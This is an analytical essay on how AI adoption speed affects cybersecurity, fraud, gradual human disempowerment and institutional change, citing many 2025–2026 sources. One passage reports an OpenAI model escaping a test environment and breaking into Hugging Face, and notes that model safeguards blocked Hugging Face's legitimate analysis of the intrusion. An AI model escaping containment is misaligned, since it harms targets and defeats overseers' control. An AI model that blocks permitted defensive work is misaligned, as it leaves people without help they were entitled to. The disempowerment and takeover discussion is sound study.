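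AI also makes laggards worth attacking when they previously weren't. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 5% chance of bringing in $4,000, or $200 on average. Nobody will put $1,000 of skilled work into it, but someone might if AI cuts the cost to $20. Murphy and Stone also think that good jobs in software have kept many capable people out of crime, and that the risk of arrest has deterred others. AI weakens both restraints because attackers need less skill and leave fewer personal traces.

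The credit agency Equifax shows how a large company with a proper security team can still be slow to protect itself. In March 2017 it learned of a serious flaw in software it used, and staff started patching at once but missed one old application. Attackers got in about two months later, and the company took roughly another 11 weeks to notice. An audit years earlier had found eight weaknesses in how Equifax handled patches and recommended automatic patching and an accurate list of its systems, but the company let the deadlines pass.

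The Equifax breach is only one case, but it suggests that the usual complaints about compliance are too simple, because the company would have been safer if someone had forced it to act on its audit. It also shows why lagging can be a rational choice for a company. The attackers took records on about 148 million Americans, and many of the harms of such a breach fall on the people whose records are taken.

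AI might have found the forgotten application, since it can build an inventory of a company's systems from logs and network traffic. Murphy and Stone accept this, but every company has a different mix of systems and has to pay to fit the tool to its own. They expect laggards to benefit sooner from AI-written and AI-reviewed code, through the products those companies buy.

### Fraud and government

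Withers wrote in September 2025 that experts generally agreed AI had so far helped attackers most with social engineering, or tricking people. AI removed the spelling mistakes that used to fill scam messages.

Much of Chismon's reasoning also applies to fraud. A fraudster knows a message worked when the money arrives, and a failed message costs almost nothing. A bank that blocks a payment may be stopping a crime or annoying a customer. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and an AI system catches 90% of the frauds while wrongly stopping 1% of genuine payments. Out of a million payments, it stops 900 frauds and 9,990 genuine payments, or about 11 genuine payments for every fraud. Somebody at the bank has to decide whether that is acceptable. Lohn mentions a similar obstacle in offices, where changing how strictly a filter treats suspicious emails may need approval from users or managers.

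Governments have most of the same problems and some extra ones. Officials have to take a new defensive tool through a long process before they can put it on a classified network, but Lohn observes that an attacker who gets into that network skips the process. In March 2024 David McKeown, the US defence department's senior information security officer, said he had been looking for uses of AI in cybersecurity and wasn't "seeing too many". A pilot by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that July found that analysts sometimes needed a lot of time to learn AI tools, and that the improvement might be negligible. Withers cites both examples, but the tools were much weaker then, so the caution may have been justified.

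Some of the delay is now official policy. The NCSC and its counterparts in the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand have told organisations to "learn to walk before you can run" with autonomous AI, according to Information Security Buzz. They worry that an agent with too many permissions becomes a security risk itself. But according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC also told organisations on 1 December 2026 to patch within hours, after two AI models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. An organisation can follow both pieces of advice only if it has people ready to approve patches within hours, and in 2025 most British businesses didn't have a policy of patching within two weeks.

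The British government also plans to use AI agents. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a system that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* says the system will need reliable and explainable AI, which is roughly what Chismon thinks is missing.

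### What defenders can do that attackers can't

Lohn collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concluded that AI will strengthen some on each side. Several of the arguments for defenders are direct replies to Chismon.

Defenders can record nearly everything that happens on their own networks and run the largest AI models over the records, on as many computers as they can afford. An attacker inside the network has to stay hidden, and risks discovery by sending out large amounts of data for an AI model to study. Defenders lose this advantage if they don't inspect their networks. Rob Joyce, when he led the offensive hacking team at America's National Security Agency, said his team put in the time to know a network better than the people who had designed it and were securing it.

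Defenders also share what they learn. When one discovers an attack, security companies can help thousands of others recognise it, often automatically. Attackers who share a method risk revealing it to defenders. Defenders also far outnumber attackers, so the market for defensive products is large.

Defenders' most valuable advantage may be that developers can use AI to look for flaws before release, while no outsider has the program. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, recommends doing this. Murphy and Stone expect it to shift the balance towards defence in the long run. It helps less for now, because most software in use was released before developers could check it this way.

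A failed attack can also hurt the attacker by revealing their methods and equipment. Maschmeyer gives the example of an OpenAI model that escaped from a test environment in 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The model took 17,600 actions within four days, and Hugging Face detected it quickly with the help of its own AI agents. This is a good argument against the idea that attackers can keep trying endlessly, at least when the target is watching for intrusions. However, when Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's models, safeguards meant to slow attackers blocked the work. This slowed Hugging Face down, and it had to use Chinese open-weight models instead.

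Another reply is that fast, automatic attacks are nothing new. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 spread by itself to somewhere between 3 million and 16 million computers, according to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier. Lohn concludes that because attackers are already fast, they have less to gain from going faster. Defenders are often much slower than they need to be, so a tool that saves both sides time could help defenders more. I think this is right about the potential, but it assumes that defenders use the tool.

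### Earlier tools for finding flaws

Kapoor and Narayanan cite automated flaw-finding tools as a precedent. Attackers could use these tools too, but they came to be used mainly for defence. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* gives the related example of reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), which took laborious manual work until specialist tools arrived.

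The main reason is that a developer can run such a tool before release and fix everything it finds, so an attacker who later runs the same tool finds nothing. One developer's work also protects every user of the program.

This works perfectly only if the attacker's tool finds nothing that the developer's tool missed. Withers asks whether that will hold for AI, since human researchers often find flaws that better researchers have overlooked. Suppose an attacker's system finds 1,000 flaws, and the developer has found and fixed each with probability s, independently of the others. The chance that at least one remains is 1 − s^1000. That is practically certain if s is 99%, about 63% if s is 99.9%, and nearly 10% if s is 99.99%. So the precedent is strong if better AI finds everything weaker AI finds, but much weaker if different systems find different flaws.

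Attackers were often the first to automate. Withers traces this pattern back to the 1980s, when malicious programs called worms began copying themselves from computer to computer. Defenders responded with software that recognised known threats. Attackers then wrote programs that altered their own code, which made up as much as 94% of malicious programs by 2018, and defenders turned to machine learning. Defenders caught up each time, but too late for people whose computers had already failed.

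A new tool is most disruptive when people first use it on old software, because it uncovers flaws that have built up over many years. Each flaw needs a fix, which every user then has to install. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) warns organisations to expect patches for decades' worth of neglected problems. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that by November, large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, though experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

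### A short advantage for attackers

Maschmeyer predicts the same pattern for AI. Attackers will find easy targets at first because defenders adopt AI late, and then defenders will gain a lasting advantage as adoption spreads. The toy calculation above gives this result for any defender who keeps pace, with usable flaws rising from 9 to 25 and then falling back to 9.

Maschmeyer's own reason is that defence depends on fast, accurate detection, which AI does well, while serious attacks depend on creativity and deception, which Maschmeyer thinks AI does badly. That last claim is the weakest part of the forecast, because deceiving people is where Withers found the most agreement that AI had already helped attackers. A better argument is that large organisations and security companies can train defensive AI on their enormous records of past network activity.

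Ellis is much more pessimistic and doubts that defence will catch up at all on its present course. In Ellis's view, the AI tools on sale protect the newest and most visible software, while state-backed hackers operate in forgotten routers and in systems that nobody has maintained for a decade. Both forecasts may be right, but for different organisations. A bank that replaces its equipment regularly can expect the recovery Maschmeyer predicts, but a water company with 20-year-old controllers may not recover until it replaces them.

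The early period could also be more dangerous than its length suggests, because attackers who expect defences to improve have a reason to act before they do. Withers notes that this can tempt states into a large first strike, and Maschmeyer expects some attackers to commit all their resources to one massive operation while it can still succeed.

Maschmeyer expects small and medium-sized firms, and allied countries with weak defences, to be most exposed. The policy advice is therefore to cut their compliance burden and help them adopt defensive AI, which would shorten the lag where it is longest. But a small firm that rents its software from a large supplier may need to do very little, unlike the airport with the Windows XP machine.

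## The case that slow change takes hold unnoticed

According to this argument, slow diffusion is dangerous partly because it is slow. Some harmful changes involve no attacker and no single bad decision. If each step is too small to alarm anyone, people have little reason to object, and each step can make the old arrangement harder to restore.

Suppose a town council that decides who gets help with rent starts using AI to draft letters. Two years later, the AI sorts the claims and staff check its suggestions. A few years after that, staff look only at appeals, and the council stops replacing people who retire. Each step saves money and bothers hardly anyone. But eventually nobody at the council has ever decided a claim from scratch, and a newly elected council that wants people to decide claims again has to build a department to do it. This is entrenchment, in which a change becomes hard or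 impossible to reverse because other arrangements have come to depend on it.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, released in January 2025, is the best-known argument that this could happen to a whole society. It was published later that year as a conference paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Kulveit and colleagues hypothesise that people lose influence over society step by step, without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in the functions they perform.

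### Why institutions serve people at all

People control economies and governments partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it matters just as much, though less obviously, that these systems have always needed people to do the work and the thinking. AI could weaken this dependence by outcompeting people in almost every role, including as companions.

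Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages, so companies make things that workers want. If AI does most of the work, wages become a small share of income and companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. People also stop making economic decisions as managers hand these to AI. Those who own shares or receive state support would still have money, but they would rely on law and politics to keep it.

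Culture has depended on people being able to support themselves. Ideas and customs that prevented this tended not to last, because the communities that held them did badly. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls this a great point. Once machines do the productive work, that constraint disappears. AI systems could also produce much of what people read and watch, and some of it might spread by exploiting human weaknesses.

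A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has a reason to keep its citizens reasonably content. If it gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, it has little incentive to represent them. If AI also runs the bureaucracy and strengthens the security forces, the state has less to fear from a revolt.

Losses in one area then spread to the others. People who have lost their wages have less money to put into politics, while AI companies have more. A government that depends on AI revenue has a reason to protect those companies from restrictions, and a culture full of AI-made material may make it harder for people to organise against the companies or the government. Voting for redistribution is the obvious remedy for lost wages, but it gets harder as wages disappear.

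Kulveit and colleagues don't think it would be enough to make each AI system do what its designers intend, because an obedient system still works for a company or ministry that has to compete with others. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They think it could be permanent and might even end in human extinction, since people need a lot of resources to live well.

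The argument holds only if AI becomes better or cheaper than people at nearly everything. If people stay necessary for a fairly large minority of work, companies and governments still have to bargain with them. The survey estimate that generative AI saves about 2% of American work hours suggests that this dependence on people has barely begun to weaken.

The early stages may not look like replacement, though. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI working alone. An accountant who loses clients to such a team would probably blame the rival firm rather than AI.

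"Gradual" also doesn't have to mean slow. thezvi points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the word contrasts with a sudden takeover, and that the whole process might take only a few years. So someone can accept the hypothesis and reject the slow-diffusion view, or the reverse.

### Small harms that end in a collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh is also concerned with gradual change, but expects it to end in collapse. Most writing on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an unrecoverable decline, is about one decisive event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

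Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Fake media have made people distrust what they see, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society might have recovered from the blackout if it had not lost its resilience over many years.

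In Kulveit and colleagues' account, by contrast, people could gradually lose influence without any collapse, while the economy grew and public services ran normally.

Kasirzadeh's scenario is a warning about rapid change as much as gradual change, because it assumes "rapid and unmanaged deployment" that leaves workers no time to move to other jobs. Slow diffusion would make the scenario less likely in that respect.

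Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. Interconnection explains why a crisis would spread further, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible, since help and knowledge travel along the same connections.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that applies to both accounts. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

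Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, too much else depended on cars to change them easily. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that technologies become entrenched as they grow more interdependent, because changing one means changing many others.

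Entrenchment can also come from self-fulfilling forecasts. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Planners expect demand for electricity to rise and build large power stations just in case. Consumers get used to plentiful supply and use more, so the forecast seems to have been right and nobody sees a mistake to correct.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was hopeless. His remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes can be discovered and undone quickly and cheaply, which favours many small units over a few huge ones, and low fixed costs over large investments.

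Slow diffusion resembles this remedy because it breaks a big change into small steps, but those steps aren't necessarily reversible. The council could have made each step easy to undo by paying a few people to keep deciding claims by hand, but it chose the cheaper option.

Croy sees a problem with the remedy. Keeping a technology correctable costs money, and if people can't predict its harms, they can't judge how much to spend. But Croy also thinks Collingridge exaggerated people's ignorance, since knowledge comes by degrees. In 1990 people could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars. AI is probably somewhere in between. Officials already know that staff lose skills they don't use, so a council can plan for that now, even if it can't predict how AI companions will change family life.

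### If nobody notices

People who worry about slow change often combine three claims: that nobody notices the change, that people notice but can't do anything about it alone, and that they notice only when it is too late to go back. Slow diffusion affects each of these differently.

Some changes are hard to see because they happen within existing jobs and institutions. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) argues that the disruption from robots and other AI with a physical body is less visible because these systems replace tasks within jobs, while earlier machines replaced whole jobs or stages of production. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not detect subtle losses of human control until they have given up authority.

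Some people may also have reasons not to look for slow change. According to *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, it isn't in a leading AI lab's interest for its researchers to engage too deeply with the hypothesis. The labs grew out of worries about power and technical risks, and have little obvious leverage over slow economic change.

Whether a slow change is harder to notice depends on what people compare the present with. Suppose the share of public decisions that people make falls steadily by 30 percentage points. Someone who compares each year with the one before will see a 3-point drop if the fall takes ten years, but less than one point if it takes 40, so the slower change is harder for them to notice.

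Someone with a long record has the opposite experience. Suppose a yearly survey measures the share with a typical random error of 5 points. After t years, the standard error of the estimated trend is about 5√12 / t^1.5 points a year. If the whole fall takes T years, the true trend is 30/T points a year, and it becomes twice the standard error after

t = (2 × 5√12 × T / 30)^(2/3) years

| Length of the whole fall | Fall per year | Years until the trend is clear | Fall by then |
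| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 3 points | 5.1 | 15 points |
| 20 years | 1.5 points | 8.1 | 12 points |
| 40 years | 0.75 points | 12.9 | 10 points |

A slower change takes longer to detect, but less of it has happened by then. In this model, doubling the length of the process increases the time to detection by only about 59%.

The advantage exists only if somebody started the survey early and kept asking the same question. The Census Bureau's changes to its question about business use of AI show how easily a series can break. Whether slow diffusion helps or hurts a society therefore depends on whether that society measures human influence or relies on a general impression of it. Nobody has yet settled how to measure it. One research priority that Kulveit and colleagues list is to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weakened.

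### If people notice but can't act alone

Suppose ten insurers could each save £3 million a year by replacing their claims staff with AI. Each insurer's dismissals lose the industry £5 million in custom, because former staff and the shops they used buy less insurance. The loss is spread evenly, so an insurer that dismisses its staff bears only £0.5 million of it and gains £2.5 million overall, whatever the others do. If all ten do it, each saves £3 million but loses £5 million, and they may all go ahead even if every manager understands this.

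Slow diffusion doesn't change these incentives, but an insurer that keeps its staff will survive longer if its rivals are slow to switch. That gives the industry, a union or a government more time to agree on a rule that binds everyone.

But the same years also give people time to develop a stake in the change. Jedlička (2026) suggests in *Why do we need social singularity?* that workers at AI companies, their suppliers and others whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a powerful bloc that defends it. Collingridge thought competition made technologies harder to control, because rivals concentrate on improving the same technology and stop looking for alternatives.

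So slowness helps most when people start negotiating early, before such a bloc forms. International agreement is harder, since a country that restricts AI may fear falling behind one that doesn't. If people already understand the problem, better monitoring won't solve it.

### If people notice too late

A change can be hard to reverse without being permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and permanently lacking any realistic way to regain it. Most examples of entrenchment, including the car, meet only the first part of this kind of test, because societies can still change course if they are willing to make the effort.

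In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo argues that each time an institution bypasses people, it weakens their ability to exercise judgement. Sahoo argues that they eventually lack the expertise and standing to challenge AI decisions, even though they keep the vote and their formal authority.

Waiting for better evidence can therefore be a mistake. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that the case for strong intervention in a complex system may weaken over time, because a late measure may no longer work, even if it is well informed. In its example, regulators might have to tackle a flaw in a widely used tool for automated share trading before the harm has fully appeared.

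The effect of slow diffusion here depends on which part of the process is slow. Suppose 10% of the council's experienced staff leave each year and it trains no successors. After five years 59% of them remain, and after 20 years only 12%. If the council takes 20 years to see its mistake, going slowly hasn't helped, because the skills disappear over time whether or not the council uses more AI.

If councils adopt at different times, however, some will still have experienced staff when the first adopters discover a problem. Those councils can lend staff, train new people and show that the old method works. A change therefore stays reversible for longer when it spreads slowly from one organisation to another, but it may not when every organisation goes through a slow transition at once. Most adoption figures can't distinguish these two cases, because they count the organisations that use AI,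 not the ones that could manage without it.

### Would people really stay passive?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, published the most detailed criticism of these scenarios in August 2026. Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group leave out social mechanisms, the recurring ways in which people interpret a technology, organise around it and change its course. In their scenarios, societies slide towards disaster without much opposition, feedback loops only make things worse, and adoption proceeds in roughly the same way everywhere.

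Jedlička cites many historical examples of opposition to new technology. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 striking American screenwriters demanded rules on AI. Jedlička also cites psychological research on reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that seems threatened. People react to predictions as well as events, so fear of a future AI could produce a backlash before the system exists. Jedlička calls a large enough reaction of this kind a "social singularity".

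Kulveit and colleagues explain how competition between companies and a state's need for tax revenue would each act as a mechanism, so the charge that there is no mechanism at all is too strong. Kasirzadeh also allows for temporary recoveries, and for corrective forces that contain the damage up to some threshold. But neither account explains in any detail why organised opposition would fail, so Jedlička is right that both leave out something important.

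The historical examples are good evidence that some people would notice the change, but weaker evidence that they could reverse it. The Luddites understood what power looms meant for them, resisted, and lost. Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct effect.

The screenwriters had more power because studios needed scripts. If AI could write equally good ones, a strike would cost the studios very little. Kulveit and colleagues describe this loss of bargaining power. Like regulators in Collingridge's dilemma, workers are therefore strongest early on, when the harm is still hard to see, and weaker once it is obvious.

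Slow diffusion could also weaken reactance. A company that dismisses 1,000 people in one day gives them a common grievance. If it instead hires 50 fewer people each year for 20 years, the people who would have got those jobs never meet and may not know they lost anything.

Jedlička concedes that early choices can lock a technology in, that societies that survived earlier technologies may simply have been lucky, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. If the criticism is right, a smooth slide into disempowerment is less likely but still possible. Violent conflict is more likely, so the criticism is not reassuring.

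### Serious harm that stops short of catastrophe

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, the gradual harms of inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and a declining free press matter far more than the catastrophes people usually discuss. They compare this shift of focus with Kasirzadeh's distinction. But Kasirzadeh's scenario relies heavily on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor worry about "the current path of capitalism". They also think these harms are unlikely to be existential.

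They give little direct argument for that last judgement, but it fits their wider expectation that people and organisations will remain in control and that people's work will increasingly consist of controlling AI. If they are right, companies and states will go on needing people, and the tie that Kulveit and colleagues describe will survive. Their reply fails if AI also becomes better and cheaper than people at supervising AI.

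The slow-diffusion view can't settle this on its own, because it is about how fast people's roles change, not which roles will remain. Decades of slow adoption could lead to either outcome. But slow adoption makes it less urgent to decide which is right, and many measures that would limit inequality or concentrated power are worth having in both cases.

### More elections along the way

The simplest reply is that slow change leaves more opportunities to correct it. An eight-year shift might span only two national elections, while a 32-year shift would span eight, along with many more court cases and business failures.

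A rough model suggests that the speed of AI's takeover of people's roles could matter a great deal. Let d be the share of roles that AI has taken over, rising steadily from 0 to 1, and suppose the chance that any one election reverses the trend is 10% × (1 − d). With an election in the middle of each four-year period, the total chance of a reversal is about 10% if the takeover lasts eight years and 34% if it lasts 32. The chance is higher in the slower case because people get more elections while they still have most of their influence.

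The advantage disappears if voters are only about a quarter as likely to act on a slow change as on a fast one. Much of the disagreement about slow change depends on the empirical question of whether the gap is that large.

The reply also assumes that elections and courts work reasonably well now. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* makes a similar objection to Kulveit and colleagues, whose framework depends on today's institutions being responsive enough for people to correct them. If institutions are less responsive than that, people have less influence to lose but are also less able to defend it.

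Courts and markets can also correct a harm only if someone can trace it to its cause, which is easier with cars than with social media. Customers can leave a bad company only if they can tell it is bad and have money to spend elsewhere. Regulators introduced new curbs on trading after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when share prices plunged within minutes and automated trading probably played a part. They had a date, a visible loss and an obvious group of companies to regulate, but would have none of these if councils gradually lost the staff who can judge a rent claim.

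## Whether AI or the organisations using it cause the delay

A hospital may be slow to use AI because AI still makes too many mistakes, or because the hospital is slow to change. The cause matters for misuse, because AI's mistakes also hinder criminals, while a hospital's slowness to change does not.

In a simple model, c is the share of some kind of work that AI can do well enough to be worth using, and o is the share that an organisation is ready to hand over. The organisation's actual use, u, is whichever is smaller:

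u = min(c, o)

An attacker working alone can immediately hand over all the work AI can do, so the attacker's use is c. If c is 20% and o is 30%, the attacker and the organisation both use AI for 20% of the work, and better models help both. If c then rises to 50% while o stays at 30%, the attacker's use rises to 50% but the organisation's stops at 30%, and better models now help only the attacker. The delay in the same organisation can therefore be caused by AI at first and by the organisation later.

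Even when AI is the only obstacle, better models may not help both sides at the same time, because c depends on how many failures the user can accept. In 2025, the best systems succeeded half the time at software tasks that take a person about 2.5 hours, according to research cited by Bengio and colleagues. They reached 80% success only on tasks that take 20 to 30 minutes. The length of task that AI could complete was doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, someone who needs 80% success on a 2.5-hour task would have to wait another 16 to 20 months, so an attacker who accepts 50% could start more than a year earlier.

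### Patel's case that AI isn't good enough

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called talk of diffusion lags "cope" for AI's missing capabilities. Companies hire people all the time, and he argued that an AI with human abilities would be easier to bring in than a new employee because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes. Hiring a person is also risky, whereas a company that has tested one copy of a model knows what to expect from the next. Patel quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into an economy straight away and expects human-level AI to do the same.

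Patel thinks AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. Patel described a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher thought it would be easy to train a model for this. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks of its own, and Patel thinks it isn't worth building a training programme for every one. People are valuable because they can learn such tasks from experience and a few words of correction.

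The comparison with immigrants overlooks that an employer hiring an immigrant has already settled who supervises the work and who is liable for mistakes. The employer has to settle these questions for AI even if the AI is excellent. That would take some time, though probably not decades.

Patel also pointed to the revenue of AI companies, which was about one ten-thousandth of what models equal to human knowledge workers could earn. Low revenue is weaker evidence that AI itself causes the delay than it seems, because revenue would also be low if organisations were slow to adopt capable models. Competition also keeps prices down. If AI did $100 worth of work using $1 of computing power, rival companies might undercut each other until they charged little more than $1.

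By November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence sooner than before. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel wrote that it had seemed at least the better part of a decade away earlier in the year. Patel now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still said that missing learning abilities made AI less productive, noting that GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but can't be a video editor. Patel's forecast changed because AI that is good at AI research might soon supply the missing abilities.

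### The case that organisations are the obstacle

Narayanan and Kapoor think that even a free product available to everyone at once would spread slowly, because habits and institutions take time to change. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology. That is a fair objection to calling AI "normal", but the paper still accepts that institutions cause the delay.

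General Motors looks like a clear example of an organisation causing the delay. The company used design software to produce a seat bracket that was 40% lighter and 20% stronger than the original. It never put the part into production, because its supply chain was set up for stamped steel and couldn't make the new shape, according to *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026). More powerful software probably wouldn't have solved this problem.

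But this example could also support Patel's view. An experienced engineer at General Motors would have known what the suppliers could make and designed a bracket to suit them. Whether people blame an overly rigid supply chain or the software's lack of knowledge about suppliers depends partly on what they expect AI to do for itself.

*The Deployment Wall* (2026) argues that because the best models are now broadly available, differences in results must come from firms' ability to absorb new knowledge. This explains why firms differ, but not the overall level of AI use. If the best firm uses AI for 12% of its work and the worst for 2%, differences in organisation may account for the ten-point gap, while the limits of AI explain why no firm gets past 12%.

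*Position* (2026) disagrees with the common view that organisational obstacles to AI are temporary, as they were with electricity. It argues that people still have to judge which tasks suit AI, and that this becomes more complicated as AI can do more. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's range, but did substantially worse on tasks outside it. GPT-4 is an old model and the range has since grown a great deal, but companies still have to find out which tasks current models do well.

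Most companies probably face obstacles from both the AI and their own organisation. Earlier research reviewed in *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) found that companies struggled with old computer systems, confidentiality and unclear rules for autonomous AI, as well as with unpredictable output and models that couldn't take in enough context.

### Using AI without permission

Looking at how people use AI without waiting for their employers can help separate the causes of delay. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that the pair look only at the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay a supplier, connect the tool to its systems and train its doctors, but a doctor can check a treatment plan by typing it into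 a chatbot. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year.

These figures count anyone who uses AI at all, so a doctor who consults it once a month counts as much as one who consults it for every patient. Doctors who consult it also still make the decisions themselves. But the figures show that people will use AI informally in consequential work long before their institutions approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from official prediction tools, so it doesn't cover this informal use.

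Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, found the same thing in organisations with much stricter rules. Between December 2025 and April 2026 they interviewed 32 people, mostly senior staff, at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. All but one organisation reported that staff used AI tools their employer hadn't approved, and the exception had blocked such tools early. One interviewee estimated that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used them. Staff had often started using unapproved tools before their employer had a policy, and many kept using them after it provided an approved one.

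The interviewees blamed slow budgets, among other things. One said that an organisation with five-year planning cycles moves too slowly to benefit from a new technology. Another said that databases from the 1980s drove staff to outside tools that were easier to use.

This is fairly good evidence that employers caused the delay in using AI to draft reports, summarise documents and look things up. The same people had access to the same AI, and they adopted it quickly once they stopped waiting for approval. It is much weaker evidence about AI agents, because nobody interviewed had seen unapproved agents at work. Perhaps agents weren't reliable enough to be worth the trouble, or perhaps most staff couldn't connect them to company systems without permission. Managers may also not have known that agents were in use, since some of the people using AI without approval were administrators who could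 install anything.

Quick adoption by staff doesn't give an organisation better defences. A water company whose engineers write reports faster is no harder to attack, and it may have more confidential material outside its own systems. Some staff had uploaded engineering drawings to public chatbots. At one organisation, software that monitors for data leaks raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. The interviewees generally considered the incidents minor and knew of no catastrophic consequences.

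### Programming and mathematics

Software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release, according to Bengio and colleagues. By contrast, experts expect the use of self-driving vehicles to still be limited in 2030 because of cultural resistance, infrastructure and regulation. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise or money to connect AI to their existing systems.

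Software developers can often choose their own tools, run tests on the code and undo mistakes, so they need unusually little reassurance before they use AI. AI companies can use the same kind of tests to train models on huge numbers of tasks with a clear right answer, which makes AI unusually good at programming. The speed of adoption in programming therefore can't show whether AI's ability or developers' low need for reassurance mattered more.

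Mathematics changed even faster. Patel recalls that in 2024 AI could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition, and in 2025 it won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize, in 88 hours. It has also produced hundreds of important results on questions that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had tried to answer for decades.

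AI companies could do this without waiting for mathematicians to adopt anything, because a computer can check a formal proof and a correct proof counts no matter who wrote it. In the model, c rose, and o didn't matter because no university department had to buy software, retrain its staff or change its rules.

The 2026 results therefore show that AI can transform a field within months if an outsider can deliver the finished product. They don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is about fields where people have to reorganise their own work. A cyberattack is more like a proof than like processing insurance claims, because an outsider can carry it out without the target having to change how it works.

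The mathematics profession is changing more slowly. In a March 2026 talk hosted by OpenAI, the mathematician Terence Tao said that mathematicians still needed new ways of working designed for AI, and compared the situation to driving cars on roads meant for horses. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Judging a new concept is also much harder than checking a proof. In an interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, Patel discussed how it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was worthwhile.

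### Inside the AI companies

AI companies should be the easiest organisations to change, since their staff understand the technology and they face few regulatory barriers. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April 2026, up from 50% in autumn 2025, and engineers approved it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Yet in October 2026 Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026).

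A little arithmetic shows how both can be true. If coding takes up a share w of the time a project needs, and AI makes coding k times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

s = 1 / (1 − w + w/k)

If coding takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it five times faster, the whole project goes about 1.32 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise this only to 1.43. If people also spend an extra 20% of the original project time checking what AI wrote, the speed-up falls from 1.32 to 1.04.

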